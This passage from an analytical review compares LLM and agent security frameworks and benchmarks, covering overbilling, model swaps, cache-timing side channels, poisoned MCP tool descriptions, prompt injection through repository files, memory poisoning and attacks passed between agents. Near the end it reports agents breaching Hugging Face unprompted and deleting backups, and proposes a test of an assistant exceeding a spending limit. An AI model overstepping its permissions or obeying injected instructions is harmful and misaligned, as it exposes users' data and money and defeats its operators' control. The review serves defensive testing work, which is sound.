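In the first condition, M* is the model in the contract and S is the system that actually answers. A language model can give many answers to one request x, so S(x) and M*(x) are probability distributions over complete outputs, including any reasoning that the customer never sees. D is the contract's measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The small allowance ε covers harmless differences, such as those that come from running on different kinds of processor. In the second condition, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published pricing rule and c(S, x) is the amount billed.

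Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens and an answer uses 2,000 tokens. The correct charge is $0.02, so a charge of $0.03 breaks the second condition. A provider could instead make the model generate 1,000 needless hidden tokens and bill for all 3,000. The bill would then match the usage but break the first condition, because the model in the contract would not normally have produced those extra tokens.

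The definition also requires that a model file run only the code needed for its intended computation. Malicious downloads therefore fall under the same goal as false billing, which affects the framework ratings below.

Some services deviate from the model they advertise. In a mid-2024 audit cited by Zhou and colleagues, 11 of 31 endpoints from nine providers produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the original Llama models. A provider may have compressed a model to save money or configured it differently, so these differences don't prove dishonesty.

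The audit compared samples from each service with samples from a reference copy of the model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical distortion about one time in four. The retailer cannot get a reference copy of a closed model, so for those models the test can only show whether the service has changed since an earlier sample.

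Other identity checks look for a model's "fingerprint", a characteristic pattern in its answers. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that a provider can train a weak model further so that such a check identifies it as a stronger one.

Billing is harder to check than the model's identity. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats overbilling as a more severe threat than a swapped model, because a false token count leaves no trace in the output. The retailer could count the visible tokens if the provider published its method for splitting text into tokens, but it could not count the hidden reasoning tokens, which often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

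### What the frameworks cover

Zhou and colleagues rate a goal as covered if the framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, partly covered if the framework deals with it only through general governance or a neighbouring category, and not covered otherwise. The table groups the clauses they cite. Where they cite a clause but state no rating, the rating in the table follows their rule. If a goal is missing from a row, they cite no clause for it.

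| Framework | Covered | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2025 | Model and user confidentiality (LLM02, LLM07); behavioural integrity (LLM01, LLM04, LLM06); availability and cost (LLM10) | Service integrity (LLM03, supply chain) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Model and user confidentiality (AML.T0024, AML.T0056, AML.T0057); behavioural integrity (AML.T0051, AML.T0054); availability and cost (AML.T0029, AML.T0034) | Service integrity (AML.T0010, supply chain compromise) |
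| Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and red teaming guide | Availability and cost (resource abuse) | Service integrity (insecure supply chain); accountability (lack of governance and compliance) |
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | User confidentiality and behavioural integrity (data privacy and information security risks); accountability (content provenance) | Model confidentiality (information security risk); service integrity (third-party components) |
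| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accountability, by implication | The other five goals (Annex A controls on the management system) |
| EU AI Act | Accountability (Article 50, marking synthetic content) | Model and user confidentiality and behavioural integrity (Articles 15 and 55); service integrity (Article 15, poisoned components) |
| China's Interim Measures and standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Behavioural integrity (Article 4, content security); user confidentiality (Article 11, personal information); accountability (Article 12, labelling) | None stated |

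The "partly" ratings for service integrity overstate how much the frameworks cover. Five of the seven groups received the rating because they address malicious or third-party components, and ISO/IEC 42001 received it for its general management controls. None addresses a swapped model or a false bill. If Zhou and colleagues had made malicious components a separate goal, the rest of service integrity would have had almost no coverage.

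The EU AI Act gets partial ratings for a different reason, its limited scope. Article 15 names particular attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, but applies only to high-risk systems. Article 55 requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The retailer's assistant may fall outside both.

Some ratings are debatable. The Generative AI Profile gets only "partly" for model confidentiality, although its suggested actions mention model extraction, which looks like a concrete threat under the rating rule. Zhou and colleagues used OWASP's 2025 list after the 2026 edition came out. Each entry they cite has a close counterpart in the new edition, so the ratings would probably stay the same, but several entry numbers would change.

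The rule also gives the same "covered" rating to two different levels of coverage. ATLAS can receive it for naming an attack, while a regulation receives it for requiring a safeguard. In neither case does the rating mean the framework reaches the tested level.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a separate review, found a similar gap around the provider. It lists threats to applications that use a cloud-hosted model and matches them to OWASP numbers where it can. Poisoned user feedback, for instance, is matched to LLM04. The review puts a dash instead of a number for an insider at the cloud company or the developer, who could read data or change the model.

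### Cost abuse

Researchers have concentrated on behavioural integrity, the goal that jailbreaks and prompt injection violate. Of the 120 studies, 53 (44.2%) address it, 46 address user and data confidentiality, and 25 address model and application confidentiality, with some studies counted under more than one goal. Service integrity has seven studies, and availability and cost and accountability have five each. Together these three goals account for 16 studies (13.3%), because one study counts under both service integrity and availability and cost.

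None of the 50 defences in the collection is designed to protect availability or cost, which the public benchmarks also neglect. OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse as a threat, though the NIST documents do not list it as a risk. This gap therefore lies more in the research than in the frameworks.

The retailer still has defences despite the lack of research, since gateways already enforce rate limits. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which appeared after Zhou and colleagues finished their search, argues that a rate limit works the same way whatever model is behind it. It also suggests borrowing the methods that payment networks use against card fraud.

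A limit on the number of requests does little against attacks that need only one request, such as OverThink, which plants decoy puzzles in content that the model retrieves. A cap on tokens per answer would limit the damage, but it might also cut off answers to difficult questions. Evidence is missing on how well such limits work against an attacker who knows about them, and on how many legitimate requests they block.

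### Side channels between customers

Providers save computing power by storing the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the server reuses the stored work and starts its answer sooner. When several customers share this cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins and check whether the answer starts unusually quickly. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents a search that recovers shared beginnings one token at a time.

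Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, detected this kind of sharing in commercial services, with caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. According to Zhou and colleagues, the audit covered 17 providers in the second half of 2024 and found caching at eight. Providers may have changed their settings since then, so a customer cannot assume the results still hold for a particular service.

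Attackers can also use encrypted traffic, without a shared cache. Services that stream their answers have sent one token per encrypted packet, and the size of each packet reveals the length of the token. Researchers who trained a model on these lengths reconstructed 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55%. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects further examples, including one that let observers distinguish between specific messages to ChatGPT and Claude or infer the user's language.

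The collection contains four attack or measurement studies of side channels, three of which demonstrated leaks on commercial services, but only one defence against an attacker who observes other customers in this way. SafeKV shares cached work only when a detector classifies the text as not sensitive. It stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who tries to fool the detector. Giving every customer a separate cache avoids that problem but loses much of the saving from sharing. In its own evaluation, SafeKV handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with separate caches.

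The frameworks do mention side channels, but mostly under other headings:

- **OWASP.** No title on the 2026 LLM list names them. They do appear in the glossary of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements. The copy in an unofficial Japanese edition, *付録 A*, defines side-channel attacks and mentions hidden communication through timing in shared AI infrastructure. A definition is not a requirement, so testers should look in the standard's infrastructure chapter for one on separating customers.
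- **ATLAS.** AATMF, a community catalogue of attacks, links its side-channel entry on cache timing to AML.T0024, the general technique for extracting information through a model's interface. AATMF uses the same link for a second side-channel entry, which suggests that its compilers found no closer match.
- **NIST.** An earlier edition of AI 100-2, in a summary by the security company Venafi, includes side channels as a way to extract a model. The victim there is the model's owner, whereas cache timing exposes other customers' prompts.

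OWASP's "covered" rating for user confidentiality therefore hides a gap. The rating is based on sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, and a red team could test both thoroughly by reading the assistant's answers, without measuring response times. AATMF links one of its side-channel entries to OWASP's LLM02 and the other to LLM06. LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025, so the second link presumably uses the numbering of an older edition.

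MITRE is aware of the problem, as some of its researchers have demonstrated a related attack. In *Spill The Beans* (2025), researchers from MITRE and Worcester Polytechnic Institute ran a hostile program on the same hardware as a model. They recovered tokens the model was generating by watching which entries it loaded into the processor's cache, according to Semiconductor Engineering's summary, *Cache Side-Channel Attacks On LLMs (MITRE, WPI)*. NVIDIA, whose processors run many of these services, also warns in its security guidance that shared prompt beginnings can become a timing side channel.

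### How reliable the counts are

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, they kept 91, then added 29 by following references and running targeted searches. They tried to include all relevant studies except on behavioural integrity, which has by far the largest literature. There they took only representative studies, so behavioural integrity's true share of the research is probably higher than 44.2%.

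The collection still has gaps in the neglected areas. Its five studies of availability and cost do not include the denial-of-service attack ThinkTrap. According to the references in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), ThinkTrap appeared in February 2026 at NDSS, a security conference that Zhou and colleagues prioritised. The collection also omits *IMMACULATE*, the study of fingerprint spoofing, and *Token Inflation* (2026), which concerns overcharging by dishonest providers. All three came out by June.

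Adding these four papers would raise the combined share of the three neglected goals from 13.3% to 16.1% (20 of 124). The imbalance would remain, but the claim that only two attack or measurement studies examine providers that misreport their service would need correcting.

The second author independently coded 30 of the 120 studies. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for whether researchers had tested a defence against attacks designed to defeat it to 0.94 for whether a study was an attack, a measurement or a defence. This is good agreement for work that involves judgement, but Zhou and colleagues report no such figure for the framework ratings, so the comparison of frameworks is less certain than the counts of papers.

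### The AI Defense Matrix

An organisation can also look for gaps in its own defences without starting from a list of attacks. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* describes the AI Defense Matrix, which he wrote with Sounil Yu. Its eight rows are kinds of asset: AI-workload platforms, AI coding and orchestration tools, AI-generated code, AI traffic, AI models, training data, runtime AI data and AI agent identities. Its six columns are the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

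For each of the grid's 48 cells, the user asks whether the organisation has a process or technology that does that job for that asset. Zeltser recommends starting with the Govern column, to settle who owns each asset and how much risk is acceptable, and then listing the empty cells. The table matches the five layers with their closest rows and gives an empty cell that the retailer might find. The matches are approximate.

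| Layer | Closest asset class | Possible empty cell |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply | AI models | Detect: nobody would notice if the provider replaced the model |
| Inference runtime | AI-workload platforms | Identify: nobody knows whether the provider shares its cache among customers |
| Interface and metering | AI traffic | Detect: no alert goes off when token use suddenly rises |
| Context assembly | Runtime AI data | Recover: staff cannot restore the document index after someone poisons it |
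| Output | AI agent identities | Respond: nobody on duty can withdraw the assistant's permission to issue refunds |

The matrix helps expose missing owners and recovery plans, which a list of attacks can easily leave out. It is less useful for judging the quality of defenses, because one weak filter is enough to fill a cell, and a filled cell doesn't show which attacks the filter stops. The matrix also has no row for usage costs, so the retailer would have to remember to ask about token counts under AI models or AI traffic.

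### Who can test the provider's layers

An application tester could object that much of this is the provider's job. The retailer's red team can send hostile emails to the assistant but cannot inspect the servers that run the model. OWASP's *R7*, an older page on shared cloud systems, warns that some cloud providers may not let individual customers audit shared infrastructure. Of the 50 defences in the collection, 30 need the provider's cooperation, including every cryptographic or hardware mechanism that protects customers from the provider itself.

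Some publishers already divide the work along these lines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for checking infrastructure security and customer separation. The organisation publishes separate guidance for another provider role, *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*. On this view, a list of risks for application developers can reasonably leave out the runtime.

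The objection holds for OWASP's LLM list, but not for the whole set of frameworks. Providers also use ATLAS and NIST's publications, and none of the seven groups includes a requirement on how a provider should prove its token counts.

Outsiders can also test more of the runtime than the objection suggests. Gu and colleagues detected shared caches using only response times. obormot's personal blog post, *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, includes a guide to testing commercial services this way. The retailer could use two of its own accounts to avoid putting other customers' data at risk. It would send a long, unusual prompt from the first account, then time the same prompt from the second. If the second answer repeatedly starts much sooner than answers to new prompts of the same length, the accounts probably share a cache. The retailer should first check that the provider's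 terms allow the test and that the provider treats the two accounts as separate customers, even though one company owns both.

No similar test can verify hidden tokens, so the retailer has to cover billing in its contract. It could ask for token logs, a right to audit them and notice before any change of model. OWASP suggests using the AISVS requirements when choosing AI suppliers, which would give the retailer a set of questions to ask about infrastructure.

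A stronger option is attestation, in which protected hardware produces cryptographic proof of the software it is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists it among the guarantees a provider can offer. Attestation could show the retailer that the agreed model was running, but it would confirm the bill only if the attested software also counted the tokens.

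## Coverage of agents, tool protocols and other system types

The retailer's assistant can issue refunds and send email, so an attack on it can do more damage than one on a chatbot that only writes text. The damage could spread further if the retailer used separate agents for reading emails, checking orders and paying refunds, because each would act on what the others sent. A warehouse robot can injure someone, and a fraud detector takes no written instructions, so a framework that suits one of these systems may omit the main threats to another.

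### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share tools, memory or messages. They wrote the paper for Crew Scaler, an organisation awaiting non-profit status, in response to a NIST request for information.

The team first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. A generative AI model then went through it part by part and proposed about 1,700 candidate threats, explaining why each differs from known threats to a single model. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories.

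The items are plausible threats, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that attackers have used them all. Their search for evidence on each threat is still under way. Many items also combine several threats. In one item on approvals, for example, a framework gets a single score for three threats: reviewers who approve everything because they are tired, malicious web code that hijacks a keyboard shortcut, and requests that go through automatically when nobody answers in time.

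A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means direct and specific mitigation. Nguyen and colleagues count an item as covered if it scores 2 or 3. The table shows the frameworks for which both counts can be calculated from their figures.

| Framework | Publisher | Covered (2 or 3) | Direct mitigation (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Security Initiative | OWASP | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
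| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | US Department of Defense's digital and AI office (CDAO) | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Two authors at Amazon Web Services | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| ATLAS | MITRE | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |
| Multilayer Framework for AI security | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 98 (50.8%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| AI RMF, scored together with AI 100-2 | NIST | 94 (48.7%) | 10 (5.2%) |
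| AI Accountability Framework | US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 79 (40.9%) | 0 |
| A2A Scanner, for messages between agents | Cisco | 28 (14.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Responsible AI Guidelines | US Defense Innovation Unit | 12 (6.2%) | 0 |

OWASP leads on both measures, but its coverage falls from 65.3% to about one-seventh if only direct mitigation counts, while ATLAS rises from fourth place to second. The 65.3% is for a suite of five OWASP documents, which includes threat models and detailed controls as well as the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, so a retailer that has worked through only the ten risks can't claim that figure.

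A framework can easily score 2 on an item, and many of these scores reflect general controls that don't name the threat. The GAO published its framework in 2021, before agents built on language models were common, and Nguyen and colleagues say it contains no specific technical controls. It still covers 41% of the items because its general duties on data security, traceability and human supervision are somewhat relevant to them. ENISA's framework covers just over half, although Nguyen and colleagues say it has no guidance on prompt injection or on attacks that exploit trust between agents.

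A score of 3 is closer to the controlled level, since it requires a specific mitigation. The scale doesn't measure whether a framework gives a test procedure. The 16 frameworks also exclude two documents written for testers, OWASP's AI Testing Guide and the Cloud Security Alliance's red teaming guide for agents. A low score for the field as a whole therefore doesn't prove that testers have no guidance.

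Some of the rankings depend on very small differences. Nguyen and colleagues rank the CDAO toolkit first for developing and operating agents. Their averages imply that it beats OWASP by 54 points to 53 on the 28 development items, and by 180 to 179 on the 109 operational items. Changing one score in each group would produce a tie, and they don't report having a second person score the frameworks. OWASP's lead in agent design is larger, with an average of 2.05 against 1.73 for ATLAS.

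Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of ATLAS with 14 tactics and the techniques that MITRE added in spring 2025. The 2026.07 release has 16 tactics, so a retailer using it may find that it covers more than the score suggests.

### A scale without a zero

A framework that doesn't cover a threat at all still gets 1 point for it, so every average looks better than it should. OWASP scores 1 on 67 items, 2 on 98 and 3 on 28, for a total of 347 points, or 1.798 per item. That average is 60% of the maximum of 3, but only 40% of the way from the minimum of 1 to the maximum.

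Nguyen and colleagues make this correction in their overall ranking. They rescale the average so that 1 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1, then weight it at 60% and the share of covered items at 40%. OWASP scores 0.6 × 0.399 + 0.4 × 0.653 = 0.50, ahead of the CDAO toolkit at 0.449 and ATFAA-SHIELD at 0.445. The researchers do not correct the category averages, so the next table adds the rescaled figure.

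| Category | Items | Average across 16 frameworks | Share of the range from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | 34 | 1.231 | 12% |
| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 | 17% |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | 1.369 | 18% |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | 1.543 | 27% |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | 1.578 | 29% |

The table shows the three weakest categories and the two strongest. The weakest three contain 102 of the 193 items, so they lower every framework's overall coverage. If the AI model had proposed fewer threats in those areas, all the coverage figures would probably be higher.

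Non-determinism means an agent may act differently when given the same input twice. It is a property of language models rather than an attack, which partly explains why catalogues of attacks barely cover it. It still affects every test. If the retailer's assistant pays a wrong refund in 1% of attempts, 50 tests will miss the fault about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The CDAO toolkit scores best in this category, at 1.68, because it requires continuous monitoring for changes in behaviour.

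Nguyen and colleagues found minimal guidance on more technical kinds of data leakage, such as leaks through streamed answers, GPU memory and traffic patterns at load balancers. These leaks overlap with the side channels that the frameworks also neglect in hosted services.

Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category, but their results contradict this. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 identity and provenance items, for a total of 41 points, which is 22 above the minimum of 19. Each covered item adds at most two points, so OWASP must cover at least 11 of the 19. The claim probably restates a chart caption, according to which no category reaches an average of 1.6 across all 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues treat 1.6 as the point at which most frameworks provide meaningful coverage, but a category can average less than that even when most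 frameworks cover it. If nine frameworks scored 2 on every item and seven scored 1, the average would be 1.56.

Five items score 1 for every framework:

- attacks that exploit an agent's efforts to save resources;
- data leakage through Monte Carlo tree search, in which an agent simulates many possible sequences of steps before choosing one;
- unpredictable results from the same search method;
- unpredictable results from hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller and smaller tasks;
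- "other" risks of trust exploitation between agents.

The last is a catch-all category, so no framework could be expected to address it. Three of the others matter only to products that use these two planning methods. A simple assistant that looks up an order and pays a refund probably uses neither, so the retailer has more to gain from examining the many threats that only a few frameworks cover.

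### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A supplier runs an MCP server that sends the application each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The model uses this information to choose which tool to call. The protocol does not check it, so an attacker who controls a description can influence the model's behavior without changing any code. Suppose the retailer connects a parcel-tracking tool whose description contains an instruction to include the customer's full order history with every request. The assistant may then send that history to the tool's supplier each time it looks up a parcel.

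In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) divide the threats to such systems into 38 categories. They went through the protocol's specification and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each point. They then compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks and earlier research, merged those with the same cause, and kept only those for which they found evidence of an attack.

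The evidence is stronger for some threats than for others. Evidence for command injection includes CVE-2025-6514, a published vulnerability in a widely used MCP client. The primary source for approval fatigue is OWASP's list of agentic risks, and the primary source for tampering with messages in transit is its list of API risks. These lists can give reasons why a threat is plausible, but they don't document successful attacks.

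Shen and colleagues also rate four existing frameworks on how well they describe threats to MCP:

| Framework | Level at which it works | Specific to MCP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2025 | Model component | Low | Partial |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent | Medium | Partial |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Computer system | None | Indirect |
| NIST AI RMF | Governance | None | None |
| MCP-38 | Protocol and meaning of text | Full | All 38 categories |

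As in Cisco's comparison, the new framework scores best on a measure that its creators chose. The table also omits ATLAS, so it can't establish that no current framework describes these threats. Shen and colleagues fairly object that ATT&CK can't express attacks on the text a model reads, but ATLAS includes prompt injection.

Their own crosswalk shows more coverage than the table does. It places all 38 threats under at least one entry in each OWASP list. Shen and colleagues write that three of the threats have no OWASP counterpart, yet the crosswalk places all three:

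- Preference manipulation, which uses a tool's description to make a model favour that tool, appears under prompt injection, agent goal hijack and both supply-chain entries.
- A "rug pull", in which a supplier changes a tool after the customer has approved it, appears under both supply-chain entries.
- DNS rebinding, which redirects a trusted web address to the attacker's server, also appears under both supply-chain entries.

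All 38 threats fit under an OWASP entry, but OWASP doesn't necessarily describe each one. The agentic supply-chain entry alone contains ten of them, including poisoned tool descriptions, rug pulls, DNS rebinding and attackers who read the list of tools to plan an attack. A tester would have to compare a tool's current description with the approved one to find a rug pull, and check network addresses to find DNS rebinding. Under NIST's method, most of these links would be classed as subsets, so a team that tested for one of the ten threats could not mark the whole entry as tested.

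In the agentic list, 31 threats have one entry and seven have two. The table shows the seven.

| MCP-38 threat | What the attacker does | OWASP agentic entries |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-03, replay and session hijacking | Reuses a captured token or session | ASI07, inter-agent communication; ASI09, human-agent trust |
| MCP-04, privilege escalation | Gets a server with wide permissions to act on the attacker's behalf | ASI02, tool misuse; ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |
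| MCP-09, traditional web vulnerabilities | Exploits flaws that MCP servers share with websites | ASI01, goal hijack; ASI05, code execution |
| MCP-12, resource content poisoning | Hides instructions in a file or page that a tool returns | ASI01, goal hijack; ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| MCP-15, preference manipulation | Words a description so that the model prefers the tool | ASI01, goal hijack; ASI04, supply chain |
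| MCP-20, indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in outside data | ASI01, goal hijack; ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| MCP-35, planning drift | Shifts the agent's goal over many turns | ASI01, goal hijack; ASI10, rogue agents |

MCP-12 and MCP-20 are so similar that one hostile document could test both, so the number 38 overstates how many different tests a team needs. Some individual links are also doubtful. Shen and colleagues place poisoned tool descriptions under the supply chain. They define poisoned descriptions of a tool's inputs as an extension of that threat, but place them under memory and context poisoning. A red team that divided its work by OWASP entry might therefore assign the same work to two people.

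The crosswalk also shows that prompt injection covers a wider range of threats once a model can use tools. It places five MCP threats under prompt injection in the 2025 LLM list, but under five different entries in the agentic list: goal hijack, supply chain, code execution, memory poisoning and communication between agents. Marking prompt injection as covered on the LLM list is therefore weak evidence that an agent's risks are covered.

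Shen and colleagues also compared the taxonomy with five security tools for MCP. They state that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 categories, but their table lists only ten distinct categories (26%). The table's count is lower because several tools cover the same threats. Three cover command injection, and three cover the leakage that results from combining harmless facts. None of the five covers direct or indirect prompt injection, approval fatigue or missing logs. The comparison included no test runs, so even the ten may rest on suppliers' claims about their products.

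### What researchers have tested on agents

A taxonomy can list threats that no one has tried to carry out. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates these from threats that have been tried. It reviews 66 studies of agent security published from 2022 to 2026, groups the threats into 32 families, and then examines 22 studies in which researchers attacked a working agent and published at least some of their code, prompts, data or test scripts.

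The 22 studies focus mostly on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They focus less on human approval, weaknesses in shared infrastructure and attacks that persist across sessions. Sixteen tested a single agent and six tested several agents together. Only seven tested a defence. Baek and colleagues say these findings apply only to the studies they selected, since a study that published no code or data could fill one of the gaps.

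For each family of attacks, Baek and colleagues record the part of the system it affects, the boundary where it enters, the security property it violates and the arrangement of agents in the experiments. For six families of attack through tools, including poisoned tools, impersonated tools and stolen credentials, they record experiments only on single agents, a gap that a list of threats would not show. The retailer could find published evidence that a poisoned tool can mislead one agent, but less evidence about what happens when that agent passes the result to a second one that pays refunds.

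Attacks between agents can be very effective. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which direct prompt injection succeeded in 41.2% of cases, a backdoor in retrieved documents in 52.9%, and a request from another agent in 82.4%. These percentages match 7, 9 and 14 out of 17, so they are probably shares of models that were vulnerable rather than of attempts. Some models that refused a harmful command from a person carried it out when another agent asked. If the retailer tests the refund agent only with messages from customers, it will miss attacks from other agents, the most successful of the three types.

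The layout of a multi-agent system also affects its security, but no layout is safest against every attack. Chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were particularly vulnerable in a study where attackers intercepted and changed messages between agents. In another study, where one agent tried to extract personal data that only another agent held, chains were among the layouts that generally leaked less. Baek and colleagues point out that these results don't conflict, because the attackers had different powers and the studies measured different harms.

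Baek and colleagues also list 11 security benchmarks for agents. Two of them, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, were among the six that Iyer and colleagues audited. The table gives seven of the other nine.

| Benchmark | System type | Size | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Agent with tools | 110 tasks, 440 with variations | Harmful requests that need several steps |
| Agent Security Bench | Agent with tools and memory | 400 attack tasks | Prompt injection, poisoned memory and planning backdoors |
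| AgentLAB | Agent on long tasks | 644 attack cases | Attacks that develop over many turns |
| TAMAS | Several agents | 300 hostile and 100 harmless tasks | Attacks on coordination and trust |
| MCP Security Bench | Agent using MCP | 2,000 attacks | Planning, tool calls and tool responses |
| MCPTox | Agent using MCP | 1,348 malicious cases | Poisoned tool descriptions on 45 live servers |
| SafeAgentBench | Embodied agent, in simulation | 750 tasks | Physically dangerous plans |

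These benchmarks fill some of the cells that the six in the earlier audit left empty. For example, Agent Security Bench includes direct prompt injection against agents with tools, which resembles a customer typing a message to get a refund. MCP has better tests than the scanner comparison suggests, because both MCP benchmarks attack working agents. Multi-agent systems have the least coverage, since only one of the 11 benchmarks, TAMAS, tests them.

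Researchers count very different outcomes as success when they report a benchmark's attack success rate. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels: an attack may change only the model's response, change the agent's goal or chosen action, or cause harm that someone can verify outside the model. For the retailer, the assistant might write "refund approved", call the refund tool, or move money. A payment system that blocks the call would prevent only the third outcome, so a test should record which level the attack reached.

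Attacks that persist in an agent's memory need a separate test. AgentLAB plants a malicious memory and then checks whether it affects a later task. Nguyen and colleagues cite MINJA, a memory attack that used only ordinary queries. It stored its instructions more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal about 70% of the time. Because stored instructions don't always succeed, a tester should not stop after finding a hostile entry in memory, or assume that an agent is safe because it behaved well in the session when the attack arrived.

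### Coding agents

A coding agent reads other people's files and can run commands on a developer's computer, so it combines several risks that frameworks list separately. Nguyen and colleagues collect incidents from OWASP's agentic list that illustrate these risks. Amazon's coding assistant ran destructive commands after a malicious extension switched on automatic approval (tool misuse). Attackers used an instruction file in the VS Code editor to make agents email internal data (identity and privilege abuse). Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, failed to check file names, so attackers could overwrite its program files and run their own code (unexpected code execution).

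A single incident can also involve several entries. In 2025, attackers placed files containing hidden malicious instructions in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's AI assistant read such a file, the instructions made it use a second tool to take data from private repositories. Shen and colleagues cite this case as evidence for three threats: indirect prompt injection, chains of harmless tools that become harmful together, and data theft through a tool's output. Their crosswalk places these threats under goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning. Testing either tool alone could miss the problem, because reading a public file and reading a private repository are both normal actions.

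Other attacks on coding tools exploit the software around the model and don't need to fool the model itself. In CVE-2025-6514, a malicious MCP server supplied a specially written web address during login, and the client software ran part of it as a command. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of development environments. Prompt tests would not find it, so teams testing coding agents also need ordinary security tests of the surrounding software.

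Approval screens offer less protection than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues describe editors that show a suggested line of code but hide the tools that produced it. Accepting the suggestion may trigger a search for similar code or upload the developer's code to an outside service. OWASP's agentic list has an entry for human-agent trust exploitation, but none of the five MCP tools that Shen and colleagues compared covers misleading approval requests. A useful test would compare what the developer approved with everything the agent then did.

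### Images, robots and predictive models

Image attacks are easy to overlook because frameworks often list them under other names. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker hiding instructions in an image's metadata. One agent collects the image, and another receives the extracted text with no indication of its source. They list this threat under memory poisoning, in an item on parameter tuning and configuration, so a search of the main headings for "image" would miss it. This fits the modality gap that Ogbanufe and Agrawal found in OWASP's LLM list. Baek and colleagues include one study in which an image-based jailbreak spread from agent to agent, but none of their 11 benchmarks focuses mainly on images or sound.

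Baek and colleagues add physical safety to the properties that an attack on an embodied agent, such as a robot, can violate. An agent may have permission for an action that would still hurt someone. Their taxonomy includes tampering with sensors and unsafe physical actions, but the experiments they record involve only single agents. SafeAgentBench tests how simulated agents respond to tasks in ten categories of hazard. It would not show whether someone could mislead a warehouse robot by altering what its camera sees.

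Older frameworks often cover predictive systems, which classify or score things instead of writing text, better than newer ones do. NIST AI 100-2 has a separate branch for them with evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and ENISA's framework also names evasion and poisoning. ATLAS marks the techniques that apply to predictive AI. If the retailer uses a model to score refund claims for fraud, a customer could carry out an evasion attack by changing small details until a false claim passes. A team working only from OWASP's lists for language models and agents would have little reason to test for this. If the assistant relies on the fraud score before it pays a refund, the team needs frameworks for both kinds of system.

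### Breaches without a human attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker behind the breach. Most security frameworks begin with an adversary, so they offer little help with a case like this.

OWASP's entry for rogue agents comes closest. Nguyen and colleagues report that it includes agents that destroyed data without an attacker's involvement and gives the example of an agent that deletes backups to save money. Google's guidance on secure agents, which they also scored, lists "rogue actions" as one of two main risks and calls for human controllers, limited powers and records of what agents do. Both documents prescribe controls, but they deal mainly with an organisation's own agents, and Hugging Face was an outside party. An outside victim can use ordinary intrusion defences but cannot limit the agent's permissions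 or switch it off.

The other frameworks fit such a breach less well. ATLAS arranges techniques by an adversary's goals, so it could help investigators describe the steps of the breach more than its cause. In MCP-38, the two threats linked to rogue agents are planning drift, which an attacker induces, and missing logs, which make any breach harder to trace. Baek and colleagues include deceptive behaviour only if someone induced it, implanted it or could exploit it, and they don't treat general failures of alignment as attacks. Each of the 22 experimental studies they collected also had to include a concrete attack, so these studies can't show how often agents cause harm unprompted.

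Testing for this risk requires a different set-up because the tester plants no hostile content. The retailer could give its assistant a queue of genuine refund claims, set a spending limit too low to pay them all, and record every action it tries. The assistant passes if it stops and asks for help, and fails if it looks for another account, splits payments to stay under the limit or changes its own permissions. The retailer should use a copy of the assistant with no access to real payments or outside systems, and have someone ready to stop the test.

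## How quickly new attack techniques enter the guides

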